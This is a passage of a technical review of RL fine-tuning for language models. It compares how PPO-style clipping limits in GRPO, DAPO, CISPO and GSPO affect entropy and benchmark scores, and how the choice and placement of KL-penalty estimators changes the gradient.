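A control experiment supports the dominant-token part of the argument. If all tokens are equally likely, u is zero for each, and clipping should not raise or lower entropy. Park and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with random initial weights, which make its predictions close to uniform. They had to reduce ε to 0.02 to get any appreciable clipping. Entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data, whichever clipping limit was switched off.

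To see whether the result holds with AdamW and shared parameters, they ran a matched test on Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards. After one ordinary update, they copied the model along with the optimiser's internal state, the data and the random seed. They then ran the second update four ways, with no clipping, with only the lower limit, with only the upper limit, and with both. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, covering almost 400,000 tokens.

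| Limit switched on | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.0005 | +0.0006 |
| Upper | −0.0016 | −0.0015 |

The values are average changes in entropy from a single update. The upper limit's effect is two to three times as large as the lower limit's, which is consistent with entropy falling when both limits are 0.2. This comparison is the best evidence for the mechanism in real networks because the four versions differ only in clipping.

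### Training with real rewards

Training on real rewards lowers entropy even without clipping. When Park and colleagues switched off the upper limit and kept ε_low at 0.2, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under real ones, though less than it did with both limits on. Jin and colleagues' simplest run made one update per batch, so clipping should have had no effect, yet entropy still fell from about 0.37 before training to 0.12 at the end. The clipping range can slow or speed up this decline, and some settings reverse it.

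Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 clipping settings, combining ε_high values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 with five ε_low values from 0.1 to 0.3. Entropy changed gradually across most of the settings, but it rose sharply for every value of ε_high when ε_low was 0.1. This did not happen when ε_low was 0.15. They suggest that training may have a stable and an unstable regime. A formula for one small step cannot show where the boundary between the two lies, because runaway entropy builds up over many steps.

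They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths, three times for each setting, and averaged the results over four benchmarks:

| Clipping | mean@32 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 | 53.5 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 | 58.5 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 | 50.2 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by five points and left mean@32 unchanged. Better exploration should produce this pattern, provided that the five-point gap is larger than the noise between runs. Pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2 on the 2024 AIME but fell from 88.3 to 85.7 on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems. Pass@32 also tended to fall during training, so removing the upper limit helped mostly by reducing that decline.

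### How well does raising the upper limit work?

DAPO's "clip-higher" change, which raises ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28, is the best-known application of this mechanism. Hao et al. and Jin et al. have since tried 0.28 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported results on more benchmarks.

| Study | Model | AIME 2024 | Average over maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | 36 → 38 | – |
| Hao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.0 → 31.7 | 44.2 → 44.7 |
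| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.4 → 33.3 | 45.0 → 44.0 |

The AIME score rose all three times, but the two wider averages showed no consistent gain, with one rising by half a point and the other falling by one point. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, and Hao and colleagues also used it to choose which checkpoint to evaluate. *DAPO*'s two-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the change improves general maths ability.

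Jin and colleagues compared clip-higher with three other variants, all with four updates per batch:

| Variant | ε_low | ε_high | Final entropy | mean@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-higher | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-lower | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Clip-tighter | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | – | – | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

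The names are easy to misread. "Clip-lower" moves the lower cut-off down from 0.8 to 0.72, which means a larger ε_low and less clipping.

Every result in the entropy column is consistent with Park and colleagues' findings. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, loosening the lower limit reduced it slightly, and tightening the lower limit raised it. Removing both limits also raised entropy, as expected if the upper limit normally has the stronger effect, but only to 0.067, far below the starting value of 0.37. Hao and colleagues had a similar result when they set ε_high to 5 and ε_low to 0.99, which removes almost all clipping. GRPO's entropy still collapsed, and its average score was 44.9, compared with 44.2 under the default limits.

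The runs rank differently by score than by entropy. The default run had one of the lowest entropies but tied with the no-clipping run for the highest mean@64. Clip-higher had the best pass@64 on maths, but its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 5.9%, compared with 12.4% for the default. The reinforcement learning data for these models contained no programming problems.

Hao and colleagues swept each limit over a much wider range and averaged the scores over their maths benchmarks:

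| Limit varied | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε_high | 44.0 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
| ε_low | 43.7 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 42.0 |

Large values of ε_high made entropy rebound late in training and keep growing. ε_low had the opposite effect, with entropy rising steadily at 0.1 and falling towards zero at 0.2 and above. Hao and colleagues conclude that both entropy collapse and runaway growth hurt performance. They argue that runaway growth does so because a very random policy seldom reaches a correct answer, so in most groups every response earns the same low reward and the model learns nothing from them.

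The sweep supports the warning about extremes, but it does not show that a steady, moderate entropy is best. The default of 0.2 for both limits scored highest, and entropy collapsed in that run too. Reducing ε_high to 0.1, which should deepen the collapse, lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

Park and colleagues and Hao and colleagues both saw runaway entropy with an ε_low of 0.1, while Jin and colleagues used 0.12 and ended with an entropy of just 0.047. The number of updates per batch may explain much of this difference, since the first two studies made 16 and Jin and colleagues made four. In Jin and colleagues' runs, extra updates made entropy fall faster under the default limits and rise faster under clip-higher.

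### Is entropy the right target?

Some researchers treat entropy as a resource that a model uses up as it improves, which would make a slower decline valuable in itself. Entropy does track variety. Jin and colleagues measured how often responses reused the same phrases and found a rank correlation of about 0.88 between entropy and text diversity (1 would mean the two always rise and fall together). Entropy's relation to performance depends on the measure. Across Park and colleagues' 15 settings, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to mean@32.

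Jin and colleagues found much the same on maths, but less consistent results on other tasks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 was positive on all five maths benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59, while the correlation between entropy and mean@64 ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. On LiveCodeBench, the correlation between entropy and mean@64 was −0.89, so the less random models tended to do better. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting and other instructions, the correlation was +0.63 for Qwen but −0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the Llama figure comes from only six trained variants.

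A more direct test is to compare runs that ended with similar entropy. Jin and colleagues tried several methods of controlling it, and four of them finished close to 0.2:

| Method | Final entropy | mean@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for entropy, active below 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| KL penalty on selected tokens | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| No update for selected tokens | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
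| Variable weight on positive-advantage tokens | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

(The selected tokens are a small set with an unusually strong link between high probability and high advantage.)

Mean@64 differs by 2.6 points across these runs and pass@64 by 3.7, although their final entropies are almost the same. Conversely, the default run, the run without clipping and the run that skipped selected tokens all scored 45.0 on mean@64, with final entropies of 0.018, 0.067 and 0.209. Some of the variation in scores is probably noise, and final entropy doesn't show how entropy changed during training. Still, it is hard to predict a model's accuracy from a final entropy of 0.2.

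The training data can also change entropy, even when the clipping range stays the same. Jin and colleagues sorted about 17,000 problems into 1,000 clusters by similarity, then trained on 616 problems from the nine largest clusters instead of the full set, with one update per batch. Final entropy dropped from 0.118 to 0.024 and pass@64 from 74.4 to 69.6, but mean@64 rose from 44.1 to 45.1. On these benchmarks, the lower-entropy model was slightly better for someone who needs a single reliable answer, but worse for someone who can sample many answers and check them.

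Hao and colleagues make the strongest case for controlling entropy. Their method, STEER, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy and gives less weight to the updates expected to change it most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6 when trained with STEER, compared with 44.2 with GRPO and 44.7 with GRPO plus clip-higher. Because STEER weakens updates that would raise entropy as well as those that would lower it, the gain may come from limiting large changes in general, and it does not show that a particular level of entropy is best.

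Larger experiments also found gains from changes that do not target entropy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate its performance ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute grows. Their starting recipe already used DAPO's separate clipping limits to avoid entropy collapse. Computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision then raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and larger batches also raised it. For comparison, repeated runs of their final recipe varied by about 0.02. Either change could affect entropy indirectly, but a team tuning its clipping range to hold entropy steady would have had no reason to try them.

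## How much do results depend on the clipping range, and what shifts its best value?

With DAPO's objective, the upper clipping limit can change both how fast a model learns and its final performance. The size of the effect varies widely between set-ups, and some other objectives work well across a wide range of limits. The best value can shift because ε sets a fixed clipping range, while the actual spread of the probability ratios depends on how many updates the trainer makes per rollout, how old the rollouts are, and how closely the sampling and training software agree on token probabilities.

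### The upper limit and the performance ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest test, with separate clipping sweeps for DAPO, CISPO and GSPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and kept back 1,000 problems for validation. Every 100 steps they sampled 16 answers to each of these, then fitted a curve to the average pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

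C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. R_max is the performance ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For the team's final recipe, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of about 2,500 GPU-hours and a B of about 1.9.

Many of the choices the team tested, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly affected B and C_mid, which describe how quickly training approaches its performance ceiling. The upper clipping limit in DAPO's objective changed the ceiling itself, R_max. Raising the limit increased the ceiling up to a best range, then lowered it. More compute can make up for a setting that only slows training, but not for one that lowers the ceiling. Based on this sweep, the team used an upper limit of 0.26 when reproducing DAPO's recipe for comparison, slightly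 below DAPO's own 0.28.

A ceiling is always an extrapolation, and these runs had to be extrapolated a long way. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a DAPO run with a limit of 0.26 lasted about 5,000. On the curve for the final recipe, a model has made 65% of its eventual gain after 3,500 GPU-hours, 79% after 5,000 and 97% after 16,000. The fits also leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so for a run that stops at 5,000, there are only about two dozen scores to fit a curve with three adjustable parameters.

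Extrapolation worked well for stable training. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores leveled off near 0.65. But that run used the final recipe, and the fit could be misleading for an early DAPO run that was heading for instability. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than any exact ceiling.

### CISPO and GSPO

For CISPO, which caps the weight of a token's update, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave no significant differences. Khatri and colleagues recommend CISPO partly for this reason. However, these caps are far looser than DAPO's limits, which act at ratios of around 1.26. In *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the ratios while training a 4-billion-parameter model with four updates per round of sampling. Only 0.2% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, although the largest ratio was about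 40. If the ratios in the CISPO runs were at all similar, even a cap of 4 would rarely have had any effect, and raising it to 8 could have changed very little. The sweep shows that a loose cap needs little tuning, but it didn't test caps near DAPO's limits.

GSPO, which clips whole responses by their average ratio, needed clipping limits of a different order of magnitude. The limits Zheng and colleagues published, 0.0003 and 0.0004, scaled poorly in Khatri and colleagues' set-up, but limits about ten times as large worked well. An upper limit of 0.005 did slightly better than 0.004, and larger limits gave similar results.

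A systematic shift in the average ratio could explain the tenfold difference. Tokens sampled from one policy are on average less probable under a different policy, and the expected log-ratio per token equals minus the KL divergence between the two. If this divergence is 0.001 per token, a typical long response has an average ratio of about 0.999. That is below the published lower cut-off of 0.9997, so clipping would exclude almost every bad response from the update. With a lower limit of 0.003, the cut-off is 0.997 and most of these responses would still count. Khatri and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but if it is correct, GSPO's best scale depends on how far apart the sampling and training policies are.

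GSPO tolerated different clipping limits, but several runs still diverged partway through, and the team found no bug that explained this. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks).

### Putting DAPO's objective into the final recipe

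The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines CISPO with several other changes. To check that each one still helped, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. CISPO had reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO in the early experiments, but replacing it with DAPO's objective in the final recipe changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error of 0.02.

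DAPO's objective was somewhat slower than CISPO's. To compare speeds, the team refitted the curves with a shared ceiling and got a B of 1.77 for DAPO and 2.01 for CISPO. If both runs had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its eventual gain.

The clipping sweep and this replacement test are compatible. The sweep shows that a poor upper limit can lower the ceiling in an early and fairly unstable recipe, while the replacement test shows that DAPO's objective can match CISPO's ceiling in a better recipe with at least one choice of limit. Khatri and colleagues similarly conclude that a carefully tuned version of DAPO can do as well as CISPO in the long run.

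It is unclear whether DAPO is still sensitive to its upper clipping limit in the final recipe, because the team did not repeat the sweep there. The limit they used may have been a good one, or the other changes may have made the choice less important. Higher numerical precision in the output layer, like the choice of objective, made a large difference in the early recipe, but removing it from the final one had little effect. The team credits it with large gains, particularly for GRPO- and DAPO-style objectives, because it reduces numerical errors in the ratios. With fewer such errors, the exact clipping limit would probably matter less.

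The 0.02 margin comes from three runs of the final recipe, whose fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015. Less stable recipes probably vary more, so a difference of 0.03 between two early DAPO runs would be weaker evidence than the same difference between two runs of the final recipe.

### Smaller sweeps

Smaller studies have produced different findings on how much the exact value matters. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, average maths scores barely changed as the upper limit went from 0.1 to 0.5. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the upper limit for GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with the lower limit fixed at 0.2, and the learning curves differed noticeably between limits.

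Liu and Chen report much greater sensitivity, but for a modified objective. Their method adds limits for the two cases that GRPO never clips, tokens from bad responses that have become more likely and tokens from good responses that have become less likely. They trained Qwen3-4B with all limits at 0.2, then loosened or removed the two new ones and averaged accuracy over three maths competitions:

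| Limit on bad tokens that rose | Limit on good tokens that fell | mean@64 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 38.3 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 33.7 | 0.045 |
| none | 0.2 | 32.6 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 30.6 | 0.776 |
| 0.2 | none | 37.7 | – |
| none | none (ordinary GRPO) | 34.5 | 0.036 |

("Good" and "bad" refer to the response that contains the token.)

Changing one limit from 0.2 to 0.3 appears to lower the score by five to eight points, but a large part of that drop may be noise, since each result comes from a single random seed. In the fourth and fifth rows, loosening the limit on good tokens to 0.3 lowered the score by 7.7 points, while removing it altogether lowered it by only 0.6. If the effect were smooth, the score at 0.3 would fall between the score at 0.2 and the score with no limit.

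Runs with all limits at 0.1 crashed before they finished, but Hao and colleagues had no such trouble when they set either of GRPO's limits to 0.1. The likely reason is that the modified objective drops the minimum, which lets GRPO correct a token whose probability has moved the wrong way. Narrower limits leave more tokens without that correction. Dropping the minimum also failed badly in Wang and colleagues' control tasks. The crashes are therefore a warning about the modified objective and are only weak evidence about GRPO with an ε of 0.1.

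### Why one width does not suit every token

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), by researchers at Northeastern University, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon, explains how the spread of the ratios depends on a token's probability. A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose an update changes the logit of token j by a small amount Δyⱼ. For a sampled token k with an old probability of π, the ratio becomes approximately

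r ≈ 1 + (1 − π) Δyₖ − Σⱼ≠ₖ πⱼ Δyⱼ.

The first change has little effect on a token that already has almost all the probability. The second is also small for such a token, because the other tokens' probabilities πⱼ add up to only 1 − π. If the logit changes are uncorrelated, average zero and have equal variance, the result is a simple lemma:

Var(r) ≈ κ² (1 − π)²

The coefficient κ depends mainly on the size of the logit changes. It also includes a factor for how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, and this factor can at most double the variance.

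With κ = 0.2, a clipping range of ±0.2 has very different meanings for different tokens:

| Old probability | Standard deviation of the ratio | Width of 0.2 in standard deviations | Ratios outside ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.198 | 1.0 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 100 | almost none |

(The last column assumes a normal distribution. Clipping removes only the updates that would push a ratio further out, so the share of clipped tokens is lower.)

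To test the lemma, the team sorted 54,173 tokens into 20 groups by probability. The variance of the ratio was proportional to (1 − π) raised to the power 1.90 ± 0.14, consistent with the predicted power of 2. The fitted curve implies a κ of about 0.07 in that run. At this κ, a clipping range of 0.2 is nearly three standard deviations even for the rarest tokens, so the table shows a case with considerably more drift.

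The lemma is a less reliable guide to how often clipping happens, because real ratios include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. In a DAPO run with 16 updates per rollout, the team found that clipping affected 35% to 50% of tokens with probabilities below 0.4 and 5% to 15% of those above 0.8. Most tokens above 0.8 have probabilities close to 1, where the lemma and a normal distribution together predict almost no clipping. Liu and Chen also saw a long tail in a run where 99.8% of ratios were at or below 1.2 but the largest was 40.

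If the usual range is too narrow mainly for rare tokens, removing it for those tokens alone should help. Qi and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, starting from limits of 0.2 and 0.28. Removing both limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made the training reward rise substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but brought little improvement. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell. These entropy changes are consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

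### Two updates per rollout, or sixteen

Each update moves the policy further from the one that generated the rollouts, so κ grows during a round. Suppose each update contributes a κ of 0.05, independently of the others. With two updates per round, the second mini-batch is one update away from the old policy, and a clipping range of ±0.2 extends about four standard deviations to each side for a rare token. With 16 updates, the last mini-batch is 15 updates away, κ has grown to about 0.19, and the same range extends only about one standard deviation to each side. κ grows faster if successive updates push in the same direction.

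*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* argues that clipping can change which tokens the model learns from. A rare token's logit has a larger gradient because the gradient is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. When the policy has barely moved, there is little clipping and rare tokens dominate the update. As the policy drifts, clipping removes more of their contribution, until common tokens dominate. The team observed this reversal in the gradients of Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on maths.

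They use it to explain a disagreement between two earlier papers. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two updates per rollout and found that reducing the influence of rare tokens helped. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) used 16 and found that it helped to train only on the tokens where the model was most uncertain, which are often rare. With two updates, rare tokens would have dominated and added noise, whereas with 16, clipping would already have removed the most volatile of them.

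The mathematical argument for the reversal is weaker than the measured evidence. It assumes that a token's average advantage is proportional to how far its ratio has moved. The team reports that if the constant of proportionality is the same for all tokens, its formula produces a reversal, and so does a version with normally distributed ratios. With limits of ±0.2, however, the second version never produces a reversal under that assumption. Even at κ = 1, it gives a contribution of about 0.0021 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.0007 for one with probability 0.9. Something outside the model must therefore contribute to the measured reversal, possibly the number of tokens, since the measurement sums gradients over whole groups and common tokens are far more numerous.

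The team also trained models with both earlier methods, alongside DAPO and CISPO, using two and 16 updates per rollout:

| Method | Countdown, 2 updates | Countdown, 16 updates | Maths, 2 updates | Maths, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 73.3 | 74.4 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| CISPO | 74.3 | 55.1 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| Less influence for rare tokens | 65.8 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 26.5 |
| Only the most uncertain 20% of tokens | 70.6 | 73.8 | 35.4 | 35.0 |

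(Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, with scores for a 3-billion-parameter model. The maths scores are averages over six benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.)

Reducing the influence of rare tokens did much worse with 16 updates, as the explanation predicts. But it also did worse than the opposite approach with two updates, where the explanation predicts it should do better, and DAPO beat both methods in every column. The number of updates clearly matters, but the reversal explains only part of the pattern.

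CISPO's 19-point drop on Countdown qualifies Khatri and colleagues' finding that its cap needs little tuning. These runs kept the cap on the weight at 1.45 while the number of updates changed. A method can be insensitive to its clipping setting and still fail when another part of the training recipe changes. CISPO and DAPO lost similar amounts on maths, so the failure may also be specific to the puzzle or the smaller model.

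The maths runs also differed in mini-batch size, which was 64 prompts in the version with two updates and 16 prompts in the version with 16 updates. Both versions went through the data 15 times, so the second made four times as many updates in total. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which alone could lower the scores.

A larger κ implies more clipping, but the best ε could move either up or down. A wider range lets through more updates for rare tokens, but those updates rely on samples from a policy that is further out of date. In the closest thing to a direct test, a comparison on Countdown, the team raised DAPO's upper limit to the widest value their own adaptive method had used. The score rose from 73.3 to 74.7 with two updates and from 74.4 to 75.9 with 16. The gains were about the same, so the comparison gives no sign that the best value moved, although with only two limits it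 could easily have missed a shift.

Measurements of a single update may explain why modest changes to ε often seem harmless. Removing clipping completely from an off-policy update made the gradient about 200 times as large, while raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, rotated the gradient's main directions by only 1.3 degrees on average. Some limit was therefore essential, but its exact position barely affected that one update. Small differences can still add up over thousands of updates, as the gradual changes in entropy show.

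### Stale rollouts

Many training systems now generate responses and update the policy at the same time, so that no GPUs sit idle. By the time a response reaches the trainer, the policy may be several updates ahead of the version that generated it. Clipping can then have an effect even with only one update per batch.

Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating generation and training. In the more common one, a fixed version of the policy generates a large batch of responses, which the trainer splits into as many as eight updates. In the other, called PipelineRL, the generators receive new weights after every update and use them immediately, even partway through a response, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The trainer waits if it gets too many updates ahead of the generators.

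PipelineRL reached its performance ceiling with less compute, which the team attributes to shorter idle time and fresher rollouts. Letting the trainer get four or eight updates ahead made no difference to performance, so moderate staleness did little harm in this setup.

The paper is inconsistent about how the two methods affect the ceiling. The main comparison describes the ceilings as similar, but an appendix lists the choice of method among the few that change the ceiling. Putting the older method back into the final recipe changed the ceiling by no more than 0.02, which favours the first description.

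They did not repeat the clipping sweep with different amounts of staleness. The lemma gives good reason to expect older rollouts to produce more clipping at the same ε, but the effect on the best value is still an inference. Staleness can also vary within a run. If responses get longer during training, more updates can happen while the generators finish each response, so an ε that suited the first thousand steps may be less suitable later.

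### Differences between sampling and training software

Differences between the sampling and training software also spread out the ratios. Qi and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with identical weights in both programs and found that the ratios for rare tokens were highly volatile even before any update.

The variance lemma helps to explain this, because its algebra applies to small changes in the logits from any cause. If rounding alone gave a κ of 0.1, about 4% of the rarest tokens would start outside a range of ±0.2. When the causes are independent, their variances add, so a mismatch with a κ of 0.1 and policy drift with a κ of 0.2 would combine to a κ of about 0.22. Two teams with the same model, data and ε can therefore have different amounts of clipping if their software or numerical precision differs.

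Codebases also differ in which probability they use as the denominator of the ratio. Some use the probability that the sampling software assigned when it generated the token. Others recompute it with the training software, using the old policy's weights. Recomputing removes the mismatch between the two programs from the ratio, which then starts at 1, but the clipping range no longer limits the distance between the current policy and the one that produced the text.

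Qi and colleagues compared recorded and recomputed probabilities by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. With clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28 and recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew during training until performance collapsed. Their own method, which limits a measure of divergence instead of the ratio, was stable with recorded probabilities but collapsed with recomputed ones. Using recorded probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate takes about a quarter of the training compute.

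The collapse was traced to no more than 0.5% of updates, those where the token came from a bad response and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking only these updates, with no other clipping, was enough to stabilise training. Training was not stable when the threshold was raised to 0.8 or when the fall was measured from recomputed probabilities.

An ordinary lower limit of 0.2, which clips ratios below 0.8, should also clip these updates, because a token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 must have a ratio of 0.5 or less. It can fail to do so if the ratio uses probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those recorded during sampling. Suppose the sampling software gave a token a probability of 0.9, the training software gave it 0.35 for the same weights, and the current policy gives it 0.3. The ratio is 0.33 with the recorded probability but 0.86 with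 the recomputed one, so the update is not clipped in the second case.

CISPO with a cap of 3 also collapsed in this test, earlier than the version with no cap. In larger experiments with a cap of 5, it failed completely on one mixture-of-experts model. But it was stable in Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, including on Llama-4 Scout. Numerical precision may explain much of this disagreement. Qi and colleagues ran the small test in a 16-bit format to bring out instabilities, while Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit precision for the output layer, where the mismatch is especially large.

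## Why does the same KL coefficient act differently in different implementations?

The KL coefficient, β, multiplies a penalty that implementations compute differently. They may estimate the divergence with different formulas or put the estimate in different parts of the objective. The scale of the reward also varies, and the effect of β depends on that scale. At the same β, these choices can make the pull toward the reference model twenty times stronger on a single token, and some of them remove it altogether.

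### K1 and K3, in the reward or in the loss

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from the tokens they have sampled. For one sampled token, let

ℓ = log(π_θ / π_ref) and u = π_ref / π_θ.

The two common estimators are

K1 = ℓ

K3 = u − 1 + ℓ.

GRPO estimates the KL divergence with K3, which John Schulman had proposed in a blog post. If u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, K1 is −log u and K3 is u − 1 − log u. Both average to the true divergence when tokens are sampled from the current policy, because u then averages 1. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.223 nats. K1 is −0.47 for the first token and 0.92 for the second, while K3 is 0.13 and 0.32. Both estimators average 0.223, but K3 is never negative and varies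 much less, which is why it became popular.

The trainer can put either estimator in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a plain number that the trainer multiplies by β and subtracts from the response's score. In the loss, the estimate remains a function of the model's parameters, and the trainer differentiates it along with the rest of the objective. Early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback put the estimate in the reward, and GRPO popularised putting it in the loss.

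### What each combination contributes to the gradient

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong gradient. The intended divergence for one token is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ log(π_θ / π_ref). The policy appears in it twice, outside the logarithm as a weight and inside it. Differentiating both gives

∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ ∇π_θ · ℓ + Σ π_θ ∇log π_θ.

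The last sum is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ, the rest is the average of ℓ ∇log π_θ over tokens sampled from the policy.

Putting K1, the sampled token's log π_θ − log π_ref, in the reward gives the correct KL gradient on average, because the policy gradient multiplies the reward by ∇log π_θ. If K1 is in the loss instead, the code differentiates it after the token has been drawn, so the gradient misses the effect of the parameters on which tokens come up. This leaves only ∇log π_θ, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe as noise with an average of zero.

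Differentiating K3 in the loss gives (1 − u) ∇log π_θ. The 1 averages to nothing, as before, and the remainder is

−Σ π_θ (π_ref / π_θ) ∇log π_θ = −Σ π_ref ∇log π_θ = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

This is the gradient of a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Papers disagree about which direction to call the reverse KL, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. When K3 is in the reward, its weight is u − 1 + ℓ and its average gradient is ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). The first term pulls the policy towards the reference, and the second pushes it away.

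The table shows these weights for two tokens. The first token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference to 0.001, so u = 100 and ℓ = −4.6. The second token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, so u = 0.02 and ℓ = 3.9.

| Penalty | Weight | Average gradient | Token that fell | Token that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | ℓ | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | up, 4.6 | down, 3.9 |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | zero | down, 1 | down, 1 |
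| K3 in the reward | u − 1 + ℓ | the difference of the two | down, 94 | down, 2.9 |
| K3 in the loss | 1 − u | KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) | up, 99 | down, 0.98 |
| K3 × probability ratio, in the loss | ratio × ℓ | KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) | up, 4.6 × ratio | down, 3.9 × ratio |

(β multiplies every entry. The reward rows leave out the baseline and the penalties of later tokens.)

K3 in the loss pushes up the token that has become less likely with a weight of 99, about 21 times the weight of K1 in the reward. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, that is a push of about 4, while a typical advantage is around 1. The policy now samples this token only once in a thousand tries, so these updates are rare but large. For tokens that have become more likely, K3's weight never exceeds 1, while K1's logarithmic weight keeps growing. With the same β, K3 in the loss therefore corrects drops in probability much more strongly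 than K1 in the reward, and increases more weakly.

Putting K3 in the reward moves the fallen token's probability in the wrong direction. The token is already much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and the K3 penalty of 94 makes training lower its probability further.

### The corrected estimator in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the token's probability ratio, r = π_θ / π_old. Because r also depends on the parameters, differentiating the product gives two parts:

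∇(r × K3) = r [(u − 1 + ℓ) + (1 − u)] ∇log π_θ = r ℓ ∇log π_θ.

The first part in the square brackets is K3's weight in the reward, and the second is its weight in the loss. The terms in u cancel, leaving the logarithm. For the token whose probability fell, the weight was 99 and is now 4.6 times the ratio, which comes to 2.3 if the old policy gave the token a probability of 0.002. The DeepSeek team blames the unbounded weights of plain K3 for noisy updates that build up and destabilise training.

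Zhang and colleagues had proposed the same correction earlier in 2025, because the old policy rather than the current one generates the rollouts, and GRPO's penalty lacks the factor that would adjust for this. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) also traces a bias in common off-policy implementations to the missing factor. The omission affects K1 in the loss too. Once the policy has moved, K1's gradient no longer averages to zero. It lowers the probability of whatever the old policy sampled, which pushes the current policy further away from the old one.

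K2, which is half the square of ℓ, also gives the right gradient for a token. Its average value is wrong, but its derivative is ℓ ∇log π_θ. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives this result along with those for K1 and K3. K2 can therefore restrain the policy correctly even though its value looks wrong on a training dashboard. K1 in the loss measures the divergence accurately but does nothing to limit it.

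### How much does the direction matter?

The two directions have different optimal policies. For a reward R, Tang and Munos give them as

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref): π* ∝ π_ref exp(R / β)

KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ): π* = β π_ref / (λ − R),

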